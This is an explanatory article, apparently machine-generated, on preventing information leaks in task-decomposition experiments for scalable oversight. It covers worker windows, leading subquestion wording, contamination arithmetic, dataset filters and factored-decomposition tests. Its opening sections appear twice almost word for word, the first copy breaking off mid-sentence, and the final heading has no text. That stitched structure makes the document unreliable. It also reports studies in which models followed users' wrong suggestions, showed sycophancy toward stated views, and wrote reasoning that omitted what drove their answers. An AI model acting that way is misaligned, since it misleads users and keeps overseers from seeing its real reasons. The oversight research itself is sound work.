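# Preventing Information Leaks in Task-Decomposition Experiments

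## What is a worker in a decomposition experiment meant to know, and what counts as a leak?

Factored cognition is the practice of solving a hard question by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks and giving each task to a worker who does not see the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit research organisation that ran several early experiments of this kind, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. She can look things up and do some calculation, but if the question concerns a branch of physics she has never heard of, she will probably not have time to learn it. She could do much more if she could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, each with 15 minutes of its own but working so fast that she gets the answers immediately. If every copy also had 100 helpers, and so on downwards,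 it is no longer obvious which questions would stay out of reach, even though nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

Experiments replace the copies with real people or with language models. A decomposer, who may be one of the workers, breaks the overall question, called the root question, into subquestions. Each subquestion becomes a node, which is one small task that one worker does at a time. The node that asked a subquestion is its parent. The parent uses the answers it gets back to work out its own answer, so answers travel up the tree until somebody can answer the root question. The window is what a worker may see at a node. It usually holds the subquestion, perhaps a piece of text, and the answers to any subquestions the worker has asked. In an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the root question is "What is 351 * 5019?" and one of the subquestions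 is "What is 300 * 5019?" The worker who gets that subquestion doesn't need to know anything about the root question.

Researchers who work on overseeing AI systems test task decomposition because they expect to need it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. One proposal is to break a task that people judge badly into subtasks that they judge better, have people check those, and use their judgments to assess the main task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this proposal but notes that it helps only to the extent that each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, which the paper treats as an open question for AI alignment research. In an experiment where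 workers see very little, their ignorance stands in for the gap between a human supervisor and a system that knows more. If the workers are in fact well informed, that gap is gone, and a good score shows only that well-informed people can answer questions together.

### One claim, several windows

Take a claim about a film review: "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Ought gave it as an example in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an experiment in which people judged arguments about Roger Ebert's reviews without reading the reviews. An expert who has read the whole text supports the root claim with subclaims and supports each subclaim with short quotes. The subclaims here are invented for illustration:

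- "The reviewer admires the heroine for keeping her job after the wedding."
- "The reviewer treats the husband's objections as foolish."

For the second, suppose the expert offers the quote "he sulks like a boy who has lost his kite" (also invented). One judge sees the root claim and the subclaims, and estimates how likely the claim is if the subclaims are true. Another judge sees a single subclaim with its quotes, plus any quotes a second expert has chosen as rebuttals, and estimates how likely the subclaim is on that evidence. The argument passes only if the judges find every step likely to be valid.

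The window therefore differs from node to node. The judge at the top has to read the root claim, since judging it is his task. The judge of the kite quote must not see that claim, because knowing that somebody is arguing for a progressive stance would give him a motive to read the sulking husband as a target of satire and not just as bad acting. Multiplication doesn't have this problem, since a worker computes 300 times 5019 the same way whether or not he knows that the larger problem involves 351.

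Ought calls a subtask like multiplication "self-contained", meaning that a person can solve it without knowing the broader task. For example, someone could solve a self-contained piece of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. Questions about prose are seldom self-contained. In one of Ought's arguments, the quotes called some activists "kids" and "brats", and only the rest of the review made clear that they were not in high school. A judge with more context would have done better at that step, but the experiment needed a judge with limited context. This conflict causes much of the difficulty in running these experiments.

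### What a worker may bring

A worker may bring language, arithmetic and common knowledge to the task. The judge of the kite quote, for example, has to read English and know that critics rarely mean "sulks" as praise, while another node may need some arithmetic. This knowledge is allowed because any future supervisor would have it and because it helps about as much with one text as with another. The worker may not bring knowledge of this particular text, of the root question (unless his window shows it), or of what other nodes contain.

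Knowledge of the topic is harder to classify. Imagine four judges at the kite node. The first read this review years ago and half remembers it, which is plainly a leak of the source text. The second has seen the film. She has not read the review, but the film limits what any reviewer could sensibly write about the husband, so her position is close to the first judge's. The third has read a lot of Ebert and formed a view of his politics, and the fourth teaches a course on women in cinema. These two know only generalities, but that may still help them do better than guessing.

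There is a case for letting such generalities in. Real supervisors will have them, and no experimenter can recruit people without opinions about gender or films. The case against starts from what the experiments are for. Ought wrote that it eventually wanted judges to spot-check the arguments of experts even when "entirely unfamiliar with the domain". Judges who know the domain do not test that. So it seems to me wrong to look for one line that suits every experiment

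## What is a worker in a decomposition experiment meant to know, and what counts as a leak?

Factored cognition is the practice of solving a hard question by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks and giving each one to a worker who does not see the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that ran several early experiments of this kind, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. She can look things up and do some calculation, but if the question concerns a branch of physics she has never heard of, she will probably not have time to learn it. She could do much more if she could hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each with its own 15 minutes, and get the answers back at once. If every copy also had 100 helpers, and so on downwards, it would no longer be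 obvious which questions were out of reach, even though nobody would work for more than 15 minutes.

Experiments replace the copies with real people or language models. A decomposer, who may be one of the workers, breaks the overall question, called the root question, into subquestions. Each subquestion becomes a node, which is one small task that one worker does at a time. The node that asked a subquestion is its parent. The worker at the parent uses the answers that come back to work out his own, and answers move up the tree this way until somebody can answer the root question. The window is what a worker may see at a node. It usually holds the subquestion, perhaps a piece of text, and the answers to any subquestions he has asked. In an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the root question is "What is 351 * 5019?" and one of the subquestions is "What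 is 300 * 5019?" The worker who gets that subquestion doesn't need to know anything about the root question.

Researchers who work on AI oversight test task decomposition because they expect to need it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. One proposal is to break a task that people judge badly into subtasks that they judge better, have people check those, and use the results to judge the whole task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues say this helps only as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, which they regard as an open question for research on AI alignment. In an experiment where workers see very little, their ignorance stands in for the gap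 in knowledge between a human supervisor and a system that knows more. If the workers are well informed, that gap is gone, and a good score shows only that well-informed people can answer questions together.

### One claim, several windows

Take a claim about a film review: "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Ought gave it as an example in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an experiment in which people judged arguments about Roger Ebert's reviews without reading the reviews. An expert who has read the whole text supports the root claim with subclaims and supports each subclaim with short quotes. The subclaims here are invented for illustration:

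- "The reviewer admires the heroine for keeping her job after the wedding."
- "The reviewer treats the husband's objections as foolish."

For the second, suppose the expert offers the quote "he sulks like a boy who has lost his kite" (also invented). One judge sees the root claim and the subclaims, and says how likely the root claim is if the subclaims are true. Another sees a single subclaim, its quotes, and any quotes a second expert has chosen as rebuttals, and says how likely the subclaim is on that evidence. The argument passes only if the judges find every step likely to be valid.

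What a worker may see therefore differs from node to node. The judge at the top has to read the root claim, since his task is to judge it. The judge of the kite quote must not see it, because knowing that somebody is arguing for a progressive stance would give him a motive to read the sulking husband as a target of satire. Multiplication doesn't have this problem, since knowing that the larger calculation involves 351 doesn't change how anyone works out 300 times 5019.

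Ought calls a subtask like the multiplication one "self-contained", meaning that a person can solve it without knowing the broader task. Someone could solve a self-contained piece of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. Questions about prose are seldom self-contained. In one of Ought's arguments, the quotes called some activists "kids" and "brats", and only the rest of the review made clear that they were not in high school. A judge with more context would have done better at that step, but the experiment needed judges with limited context.

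### What a worker may bring

A worker may bring language, arithmetic and common knowledge to the task, because any future supervisor would have them and because they help about as much with one text as with another. The judge of the kite quote, for example, has to read English and know that critics rarely mean "sulks" as praise. The worker may not bring knowledge of this particular text, of the root question (unless his window shows it), or of what other nodes contain.

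Knowledge of the topic is harder to classify. Imagine four judges at the kite node. The first read this review years ago and half remembers it, which is plainly a leak because he knows part of the source text. The second has seen the film but has not read the review. She is in nearly the same position, because the film limits what any reviewer could sensibly write about the husband. The third has read a lot of Ebert and formed a view of his politics, and the fourth teaches a course on women in cinema. These two know only generalities, but that knowledge may still help them do better than guessing.

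Experimenters might allow such generalities because real supervisors will have them, and because nobody can recruit people without opinions about gender or films. But Ought wrote that it eventually wanted judges to spot-check the arguments of experts even when "entirely unfamiliar with the domain", and judges who know the domain do not test that. How much topic knowledge to allow probably depends on what the experimenters want to show. It does little harm if they want to show that ordinary people can check small steps about film reviews, but a lot if they want to show that people could supervise a system that knows far more than they do.

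Experimenters can at least measure what workers already know. They can put the root question to similar workers with none of the text and record how often they are right. This no-text baseline shows how well workers do without any decomposition. However, it can miss knowledge that helps with a subquestion but doesn't help with the root question. The film-goer may have no idea whether a reviewer would call the film progressive, and so do badly on the root question, yet still remember the husband's sulking when the kite quote turns up.

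### Leaks, contamination and permitted context

A leak is information about the root question, the source text or other nodes that reaches a worker from outside the window, or through it against the designers' intent. Workers also receive plenty of information by design. In Ought's taxonomy, for example, a parent explicitly passes information to a subquestion and sets aside part of her own budget for it. Ought (2018) put such budgets into Mosaic, its web app for tree-shaped experiments. At first, workers generally had 90 seconds per workspace, the page on which a worker reads the task and writes notes, subquestions and answers. Ought later came to prefer text limits, such as 400 characters in and 400 out, because time pressure seemed to make the problems unnecessarily hard.

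Suppose the parent of the kite node uses 45 of her characters to write "The husband in this film is a retired general" in her message to a worker. The method is working as it should, because she judged the fact worth including and anyone who reads the record can see how many characters she used. If the worker picks up the same sentence from a chat with another participant, it is a leak. A successful tree is supposed to show that small, visible messages are enough to do the work, and a fact that arrives outside those messages makes that conclusion false even when the fact is trivial. The taxonomy describes a related problem. Each worker is meant to return whatever most helps the parent who asked, but this instruction loses its clear meaning once a change at one node can affect distant nodes without going through the parent.

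Designers may also give workers extra information on purpose. Mosaic had "oracles", users with unlimited budgets and full background information, who answered the subquestions from which Ought expected to learn least. An oracle's knowledge of the text isn't a leak, but an oracle could cause one by answering more than the parent asked. The taxonomy proposes a command that lets a worker inspect the whole tree, so that somebody can catch failures that are invisible from any single node. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a language model tells a human rater the overall objective, splits the task into subtasks and explains why each one matters. The raters' knowledge of the objective isn't a leak, because the designers meant them to have it. Their results can't show what people achieve without it, but the study didn't aim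 to measure that.

Windows can be uneven without any leak at all. In the film-review experiment some judges of the two-level arguments could read up to 400 characters of subclaims plus 200 of rebuttal, while every judge of the one-level arguments got 200 and 200. Ought listed this among the flaws of its own study, because an advantage for the deeper trees might have come from the extra reading. (Part of the surplus was template text, which told the judges nothing.)

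A leak may contaminate a worker. Ought described contamination as a case where a participant's judgment on a step differs from the one he would have made with no context. Since the window is itself a kind of context, it is more exact to compare his answer with the one he would have given from the window alone. Nobody can observe that second answer. A judge who has stumbled on the root claim may give the same answer he would have given anyway, and he may not be able to tell. Experimenters therefore have to treat any worker whose answer *may* differ as contaminated, which will include some whose answers did not change. A changed answer need not be a better one to count as contaminated.

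### Four ways in

Outside information can reach the worker judging the kite quote by four main routes. The most direct is the wording of the subquestion, because the worker has to read it. A worker asked "Does the reviewer mock the sexist husband?" learns that someone has already judged the husband sexist, which the worker would not learn from "How does the reviewer describe the husband?"

Information can leak by a second route, through pointers and shared workspaces. A pointer is a label that stands for hidden content, such as the full review, and a worker can pass it on unread or open it. Pointers make it possible to ask questions about a book that would not fit in the window, but they also let a worker open the book with one click. Participants also share information outside the tree. During one of the Mosaic sessions that Ought describes, they discussed strategy in a chat, and over several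 sessions they built up a shared document of decomposition strategies. Advice on how to split questions is fairly harmless, but a remark about the question somebody has just seen may be a leak.

Information can also leak through what workers already know. A worker may half-remember the review or have worked on another node of the same tree, and a language model may have had the review in its training data. The last route is the experimenters' own framing. For example, an instruction to watch out for exaggerated claims biases every judge towards doubt before they read any quotes.

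### What a small leak does to a score

A small change in worker accuracy can produce a larger change in a tree's success rate. Take a hypothetical argument with five steps, where the tree succeeds only if all five are right and errors are independent. If workers are right 80% of the time, the tree succeeds in 0.8⁵ of cases, or 33%. Now suppose a fifth of the answers come from contaminated workers who are right 98% of the time. Accuracy per step rises to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.836, and the tree's success rate rises to 0.836⁵, or 41%. An experimenter could easily mistake this eight-point gain for the benefit of a better way of splitting questions, though accuracy per step rose by less than four points. With ten steps, the same leak raises the tree's success rate by about half, from 11% to 17%.

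| Invented case, five steps | Steps right | Trees right |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 80% | 33% |
| A fifth of answers from workers who are right 98% of the time, scattered over all trees | 83.6% | 41% |
| The same workers, gathered so that they do every step in a fifth of the trees | 83.6% | 44% |
| A fifth of answers from misled workers, right 50% of the time | 74% | 22% |
| A tenth of answers from workers right 98% of the time, a tenth from misled ones | 78.8% | 30% |

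The third case drops the assumption of independence. Real leaks may well be closer to this case, because a worker who has seen one part of a tree is likely to carry what he learned into the other parts. Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that treating correlated evidence as independent in safety assessments leads to overconfidence.

In the last two cases the outside information is wrong, or right but misleading. A judge who has heard that the film is a feminist classic may take the kite quote as mockery when the reviewer meant it with affection. Shi and colleagues offer some evidence of how much outside information can mislead, although they deliberately showed it to their raters. They compared people working alone with people who saw candidate answers from the language model Sonnet, and with people who worked through subtasks that the model Gemini had mostly filled in. On items that Sonnet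 got wrong on its own, the most common answer among three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On items that Gemini got wrong, the figures were 36.2% and 21.8%. On items the models got right, help from Sonnet and Gemini came with improvements of 7.3 and 11.5 points. These are observational comparisons, so the help may not account for the whole difference. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% alone, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. An experimenter who checks for leaks by looking for a rise in overall accuracy could therefore miss contamination on that scale.

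## How can the wording of a subquestion give away the answer?

A subquestion leaks information when its wording includes something that no worker has found out yet. The decomposer may include it because he has read the source text, knows the answer to the root question, or wants to confirm a guess. The tree then gets credit for work that nobody in it did.

### Five kinds of telling wording

A subquestion can give away the answer to an earlier step by naming it. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of questions that take two to four steps to answer, includes the question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" One worker has to find out where he died (Belfast), another which part of the UK that is in (Northern Ireland), and a third what currency people use there. A decomposer who already knows where Giles died can ask the second worker "What part of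 the UK is Belfast located in?" The neutral version is "What part of the UK is #1 located in?", where #1 is a placeholder for the first worker's answer. Once somebody fills in the placeholder, the two versions may read exactly the same, so nobody can spot the leak without knowing who supplied "Belfast". If the decomposer did, the final answer will still be pound sterling even if the first worker answers "Dublin".

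Some methods for generating questions deliberately include the answer to one subquestion in the wording of the next. *HopWeaver* (2025) prompts a language model to write two subquestions and to name the linking entity, which is the answer to the first, in the second. That makes sense for recording a correct chain of reasoning, but if an experimenter handed out those subquestions unchanged, the final answer would not depend on the first step.

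The "sexist husband" in the film-review example was a presupposition. In another invented example, the leading subquestion is "Why does the reviewer find the ending dishonest?" and the neutral version is "What does the reviewer write about the ending?" A worker who gets the first will look for a reason and usually find a sentence that can serve as one, even if the reviewer never called the ending dishonest. Letting workers answer that the text doesn't settle the question helps, but a worker has to be fairly confident to reject the premise of his own task.

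A yes/no question can reveal the parent's guess, as "Does the reviewer think the husband is a coward?" does. The open version, "What does the reviewer think of the husband?", leaves the worker to find the answer. A worker guessing blindly would almost never answer the open version correctly, but would get the yes/no version right about half the time, and more often if the parent's guesses are good and the worker tends to agree with them. Ought found that its judges tended to call claims true, even claims that the experts had written to be false. The wording may not be the cause, because those judges had also read quotes chosen to support the claims, and judges who saw only a bare claim gave it a median probability of 50%.

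A needless detail in a subquestion can be enough to identify the answer. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a question about a famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The solver is supposed to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, and then find his novel. But the paragraphs supplied with the question mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a worker asked "What satirical novel is he best known for?" can answer without knowing who "he" is. "What novel is he best known for?" would be neutral if the paragraphs mentioned several novelists. Whether a detail gives away the answer therefore depends on the supplied paragraphs, and a decomposer who hasn't seen them can't be sure. *MMhops-R1* (2025) prohibits subquestions about an entity from containing extra information that would let someone infer the answer by another route.

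The order or wording of the options can also show what the decomposer expects. Suppose a worker must choose whether the husband is "(a) brave or (b) a coward who hides behind his wife's good name". The detail in option (b) seems to come from the review. "(a) brave or (b) cowardly" is neutral, provided that half the workers see the options in reverse order. Otherwise, if a decomposer always puts his own guess first, regular workers will soon learn to pick (a). Scorers in *Omanic* (2026) check for a similar fault, namely whether a question contains enough incidental information to rule out the wrong options without reasoning.

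### Counting new words

Needless detail in a subquestion often adds words that aren't in the root question, so it can be searched for automatically. *Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that writes subquestions one at a time and sends each to a reading-comprehension model or a calculator. The example decompositions used to train the question writer were generated by another model, which was given the paragraph and the expected answer to each step. Such a model can pick up stray facts from the paragraph. For the root question "When was the 44th US President born?", it might write "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" This question is valid and has the right answer, but "Hawaii" comes from the paragraph.

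Khot and colleagues were not worried about cheating. When the finished system runs, its question writer sees only the root question and the earlier subquestions and answers, so it could never learn where "Hawaii" came from. Still, the measure they used to remove such examples suits leak-hunting quite well. Leaving out common words like "the", they computed

θ = (words in the subquestions that are in neither the root question nor an earlier answer) ÷ (words in the root question)

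and a companion figure, μ, which is the share of the root question's words that no subquestion uses. They kept a decomposition only if θ and μ were each below 0.3, their sum was below 0.4, and no intermediate answer went unused.

The content words in the root question are "44th", "US", "President" and "born". If the next subquestion is "When was Barack Obama born?", its new words don't count because they come from the previous answer.

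| Wording of the opening subquestion | θ | μ | Sum | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the 44th President from Hawaii? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | No |
| Who was the 44th US President from Hawaii? | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Who was the 44th US President? | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Adding "Hawaii" alone does not exceed the limit. The original example fails only because it also drops "US". If the decomposer puts "US" back, the subquestion passes even though it gives away the answer. Longer root questions leave even more room for this, since two new words against ten give a θ of only 0.2.

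The count can also be too strict. Another of the paper's root questions asks how many years it took for the services sector to rebound, and the system learned to ask when the sector started "to take a dip". Khot and colleagues list four content words in that root question (service, sector, year and rebound), so "start" and "dip" give a θ of 0.5, twice the score of "Hawaii". Yet anyone can infer the dip from the word "rebound" without reading the paragraph. The count doesn't distinguish inferences from the question from facts taken from the text. An experimenter could use it to flag words and then check where each one came from, but would still miss presuppositions built from the root question's own words and anything conveyed by the order of options.

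### Subquestions without answers

In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) measured what subquestions contribute without their answers. They used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions mostly require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One model split each question into two subquestions, a second answered them, and a third answered the original question using the subquestions, their answers and ten paragraphs. They trained versions of the third model with different parts of its input missing. The scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the given and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

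| Input added to the question and paragraphs | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 77.0 |
| Subquestions without answers | 76.9 |
| Subquestions with random answers | 76.9 |
| Subquestions with short answers | 77.8 |
| Subquestions with the sentences that contain the answers | 80.1 |
| Those sentences without the subquestions | 80.2 |

The subquestions themselves added no measurable improvement, and the whole gain came from the sentences that the answering model had found. This is good evidence that these subquestions did not give away answers to this model, but weak evidence about wording in general. The decomposer had not read the paragraphs, so it had no answers to reveal, and it mostly copied words from the original question. The model that combined the results also had the question and all ten paragraphs, while a worker in a factored cognition experiment may have only the subquestion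 and a short quote, so a hint could help the worker much more.

A rare leak can also go unnoticed in an average score. Scores varied by about 0.2 points between training runs, and the average would rise by the same amount if one subquestion in 500 turned a completely wrong answer into a right one. A proper test of wording would need a decomposer who has read the text, a worker who has not, and current models, since the language models of 2020 may have missed hints that today's would catch.

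### Taking away the input

Trivedi and colleagues tested wording from the other side. They removed what a subquestion was supposed to need and checked whether a model could answer it anyway. They did this to stop models from taking shortcuts through their dataset, in these steps:

1. They collected pairs of simple questions from existing reading-comprehension datasets, such that the second question mentions the answer to the first. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
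2. They masked the mention, which left "Who succeeded ___?"
3. They mixed the paragraph containing the answer with nine others, which they found by searching with the masked question so that they would look relevant.
4. They trained two copies of Longformer, a language model for long texts, on some of the masked questions and had them answer others. By rotating the groups they got two predictions for every question.
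5. They kept a masked question only if the models did badly on it. The average F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 1) had to be at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models also failed to pick out the right paragraph reliably.
6. They gave the opening question of each pair to similar models without any paragraphs, and kept it only if the average F1 was below 0.5, so that a model couldn't simply know the answer.

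They took this trouble because a model can sometimes do better by guessing the last answer than by working through every step. As in the earlier five-step argument, a model that gets each step right with probability p gets all k steps right with probability at most pᵏ. But if it can answer the last step without the earlier answers with probability r, it can skip the other steps and be right with probability up to r, however long the chain. If p is 0.8, working through four steps succeeds at most 41% of the time, so skipping is the better strategy for a model that can guess the last step half the time.

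Only 26.5% of the questions passed the test with the key name masked. Their writers were asking ordinary questions about a paragraph and had no reason to give anything away. Some questions may have failed more because the nine distractors were weak than because of the wording, but questions written without special care often seem to contain enough to identify the answer even without the key name.

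When Trivedi and colleagues built a version of the dataset without this filter, a model that could read only one paragraph scored 59.2 F1 instead of 32.0. A model that could read all the paragraphs rose too, from 42.3 to 60.6. Its advantage from seeing everything thus shrank from 10.3 points to 1.4, and an experimenter who took its score as proof of multi-step reasoning would have been badly wrong. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because a language model wrote the combined questions in the unfiltered version and people wrote them in the other.)

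The same procedure would work for factored cognition. An experimenter could blank out whatever the parent was supposed to supply and give the rest to people who work on no other part of the tree. If they do nearly as well as workers with the full subquestion, the wording is giving away the answer. The test has two weaknesses. It can't catch a decomposer who includes a name he should have left for a worker to find, because the test removes that name. And a pass shows only that one particular solver couldn't answer the masked subquestion. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filtering on the finished validation set with models trained on the final data, only 79.0% of the masked questions passed.

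### Checks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still rely on that filter. *ConRAG* (2026) uses the dataset and describes its condition as if it always held, although the fifth that failed the repeat test suggests it doesn't. The models used for filtering are also several generations old, and a current model might fill many of the gaps from memory.

Several newer projects include checks on wording in their instructions. In *SteerSearch* (2026), a judging model compares each subquestion with the correct answer and rejects any that reveals the answer or a recognisable alias that was not in the original question. It also rejects a chain if an intermediate subquestion already singles out the final answer, because the later subquestions are then unnecessary. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) requires that the root question not mention the linking entity and not be answerable from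 either of the two passages alone. These checks take less work than masking and cover more kinds of leak, but they depend on the judge recognising what a reader who doesn't know the answer would infer, which is hard when the judge can see the answer. The "shortcut test" in *Omanic* is closer to a real trial, because the scorer has to try to reach the answer from the last part of the question or from general knowledge.

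*MosaicLeaks* (2026) concerns privacy, but its method could help fill the gap that masking leaves. An observer sees only an AI agent's web searches and tries to guess the subquestions behind them. A judge then scores the guesses from 1 (nothing useful) to 5 (several subquestions, or most of the structure, guessed correctly). An experimenter could test a decomposition the same way by showing a fresh reader one subquestion and asking them to guess the root question and the answers to the other nodes. A reader who sees "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?" will not guess the currency question, but may well guess that somebody asked where something happened and that the answer was Belfast.

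### Safeguards

Fixed templates leave a decomposer little room to hint. Trivedi and colleagues took some of their subquestions from databases of facts, in a bare form such as "UHF ≫ distributed by", which presupposes very little but is awkward to read. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) used a language model to rewrite 2,304 of the 6,404 subquestions in the development set as ordinary English. The example above became "Which company distributed UHF?", so the worker now knows that the distributor is a company. The hint is tiny, but it shows how easily fluent wording adds information. Templates also suit some subjects better than others. "Who distributed X?" covers many films, but no short list of templates would cover what a critic might mean by a joke.

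A placeholder such as "#1" hides a name that would otherwise appear in the subquestion. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model works through the dataset's subquestions and its own earlier answers replace the placeholders, so a wrong answer in one step carries over into the next, as it should in a fair test. But someone has to fill the placeholder before the worker can do much. *SteerSearch* bars unfilled placeholders and phrases like "that person" because nobody can search for them. A placeholder also hides only the name it replaces. "What part of the UK is #1 located in?" still mentions the UK, so a worker who knows the root question can stop there and answer "pound sterling".

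A decomposer who doesn't know the answer can't reveal it, but may not know what to ask. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) tried a compromise when they built StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions whose steps are not obvious from the wording. To answer "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?", for example, one has to ask what the battery is made of and at what temperature that melts. Workers wrote the subquestions before anyone matched those subquestions with Wikipedia paragraphs, to avoid bias from seeing the text. But the same workers received the yes/no answer and the facts the question writer had in mind, because without guidance some wrote steps that nobody could answer.

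Experts then read 100 of these decompositions and judged whether each could have come from a person who didn't already know the answer. They thought 89% could have, while the other 11% might depend on knowing the answer. With a sample of 100, the true share that might depend on it could plausibly be from 6% to 19%. Geva and colleagues also had two workers decompose each of 50 questions, and 44 of the pairs followed the same line of reasoning, but the question writer's facts may have steered both workers the same way. The order of tasks therefore protected the subquestions from Wikipedia's wording but not from the question writer's knowledge.

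Where a yes/no question is unavoidable, experimenters can ask one group how likely it is that the reviewer admires the husband, and another how likely it is that he doesn't. If the groups answer 70% and 60%, the total is 30 points over 100%, which suggests that people are agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Subtracting the second answer from 100% gives 40%, and averaging that with the first gives 55%, which is probably a better estimate than either. This method needs twice as many workers, and it doesn't correct for a presupposition that both versions share, as when "Does the reviewer mock the sexist husband?" and "Does the reviewer spare the sexist husband?" both call him sexist.

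### When neutral wording misleads

Strictly neutral wording can make answers less accurate, because it sometimes leaves out a detail that the worker needs. In Ought's experiment, for example, the claim was that the film features "a group of high-school activists", but the reviewer used "kids" and "brats" to mean immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate.

Ought describes this as a common pattern, in which a short quote makes a false claim seem more than 60% likely and the full review brings that below 10%. (These figures describe the pattern and are not measurements for this claim.) For that to happen, the rest of the review must shift the odds against the claim by a factor of at least 13.5, from 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against. Sometimes a rebuttal of 300 characters, instead of the permitted 200, would have been enough, but sometimes the relevant remarks were scattered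 over a review of 5,000 characters and no short quote could have rebutted the claim.

A decomposer could solve the problem in a few words by asking "Are the activists in high school, given that one of them has a college degree?" By the standards above this question is telling, because it brings in a new fact from the text and makes one answer look much better than the other. The neutral version, "Are the activists in high school?", leads the judge to the wrong answer when combined with the two quotes. Ought suggested letting people write rebuttals in their own words instead of only quoting. A rebuttal could then mention the college degree, but it could also make a bare assertion such as "the reviewer obviously means adults", which a judge without the review can't check. Under the proposal a rebuttal could therefore have supporting quotes and a rebuttal of its own, so that other judges could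 test it like any other claim.

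## Does hiding the original question from workers change their answers?

An experimenter can hide the root question more reliably from a language model than from a person, who can't forget a question on request. A model's context is the text it reads before it answers, and the model can use only that text and what it learned in training. Sending each subquestion in a separate context therefore keeps the root question out of view. Two teams tested this isolation in 2023, and it changed the answers in both experiments. The models repeated fewer wrong suggestions and mistakes when they couldn't read them. In one experiment, isolation also lowered accuracy by about four points.

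### Factored decomposition

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The paper compares three ways of answering questions such as "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?"

With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then picks an answer. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes a subquestion ("When was the band The Shins formed?"), answers it at once, and carries on in the same context, so it can always read the root question. Factored decomposition uses the same format of subquestions and answers but separates the work into stages:

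1. **Decomposition.** The model reads the root question and its answer options and lists subquestions. A subquestion may contain a placeholder for the answer to another one.
2. **Answering.** The model gets each subquestion that has no open placeholder in a new context, along with general instructions and a few worked examples. It can reply "Unknown". The answers go back to the decomposer, which fills in placeholders, edits or drops the remaining subquestions, and repeats the process until it signals that it has enough.
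3. **Recomposition.** The model reads the root question, the options, and all the subquestions and answers, and picks an option.

The same model handled all three stages and saw the root question in every stage except answering. It was an Anthropic assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets: HotpotQA (yes/no questions only), StrategyQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

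The team then tried to mislead the model. In one test, the user named a wrong option as the likely answer and asked what the model thought. In another, every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer, and the team counted only questions where A was wrong. In two further tests, the team either cut the written reasoning short or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning.

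| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example has answer A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Answers that change after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |

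Comparing the two kinds of decomposition is the best way to judge isolation, because both use subquestions but only one hides the root question from the workers. A wrong suggestion lowered the model's score by 29.1 points when everything was in one context and by 9.2 points when the workers were isolated. In the samples the team checked, the suggestion never appeared in the written reasoning, so a reader could not have seen why the answers changed.

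Subtracting these losses from the original accuracy leaves about 73% for factored decomposition, 65% for chain of thought and 57% for decomposition in one context. Factored decomposition, originally the least accurate method, thus became the most accurate when users made wrong suggestions. It is more accurate overall than decomposition in one context once about one question in five includes a wrong suggestion, assuming the rest include none. The threshold is about one in three when the alternative is chain of thought.

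The remaining loss of 9.2 points could have occurred because the decomposer wrote the user's guess into a subquestion or because the recomposer ignored answers that contradicted the guess. The experiment didn't separate these explanations. The results for "always A" add little, since all three methods with written-out reasoning performed well, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the gain of 2.1 points to noise.

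In another test, the researchers gave the model questions about philosophy, politics and language technology from users who had first described their own views. A model that ignored those views would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of cases with chain of thought, 5.2% with decomposition in one context and 14.7% with factored decomposition. The researchers did not trust the last figure as evidence of less sycophancy, because the model was openly trying to answer according to the user's views. With isolated workers, it probably failed to write subquestions that conveyed those views. A worker can give a less biased answer because information was left out by accident, and the score alone won't show when this has happened.

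### The price of isolation

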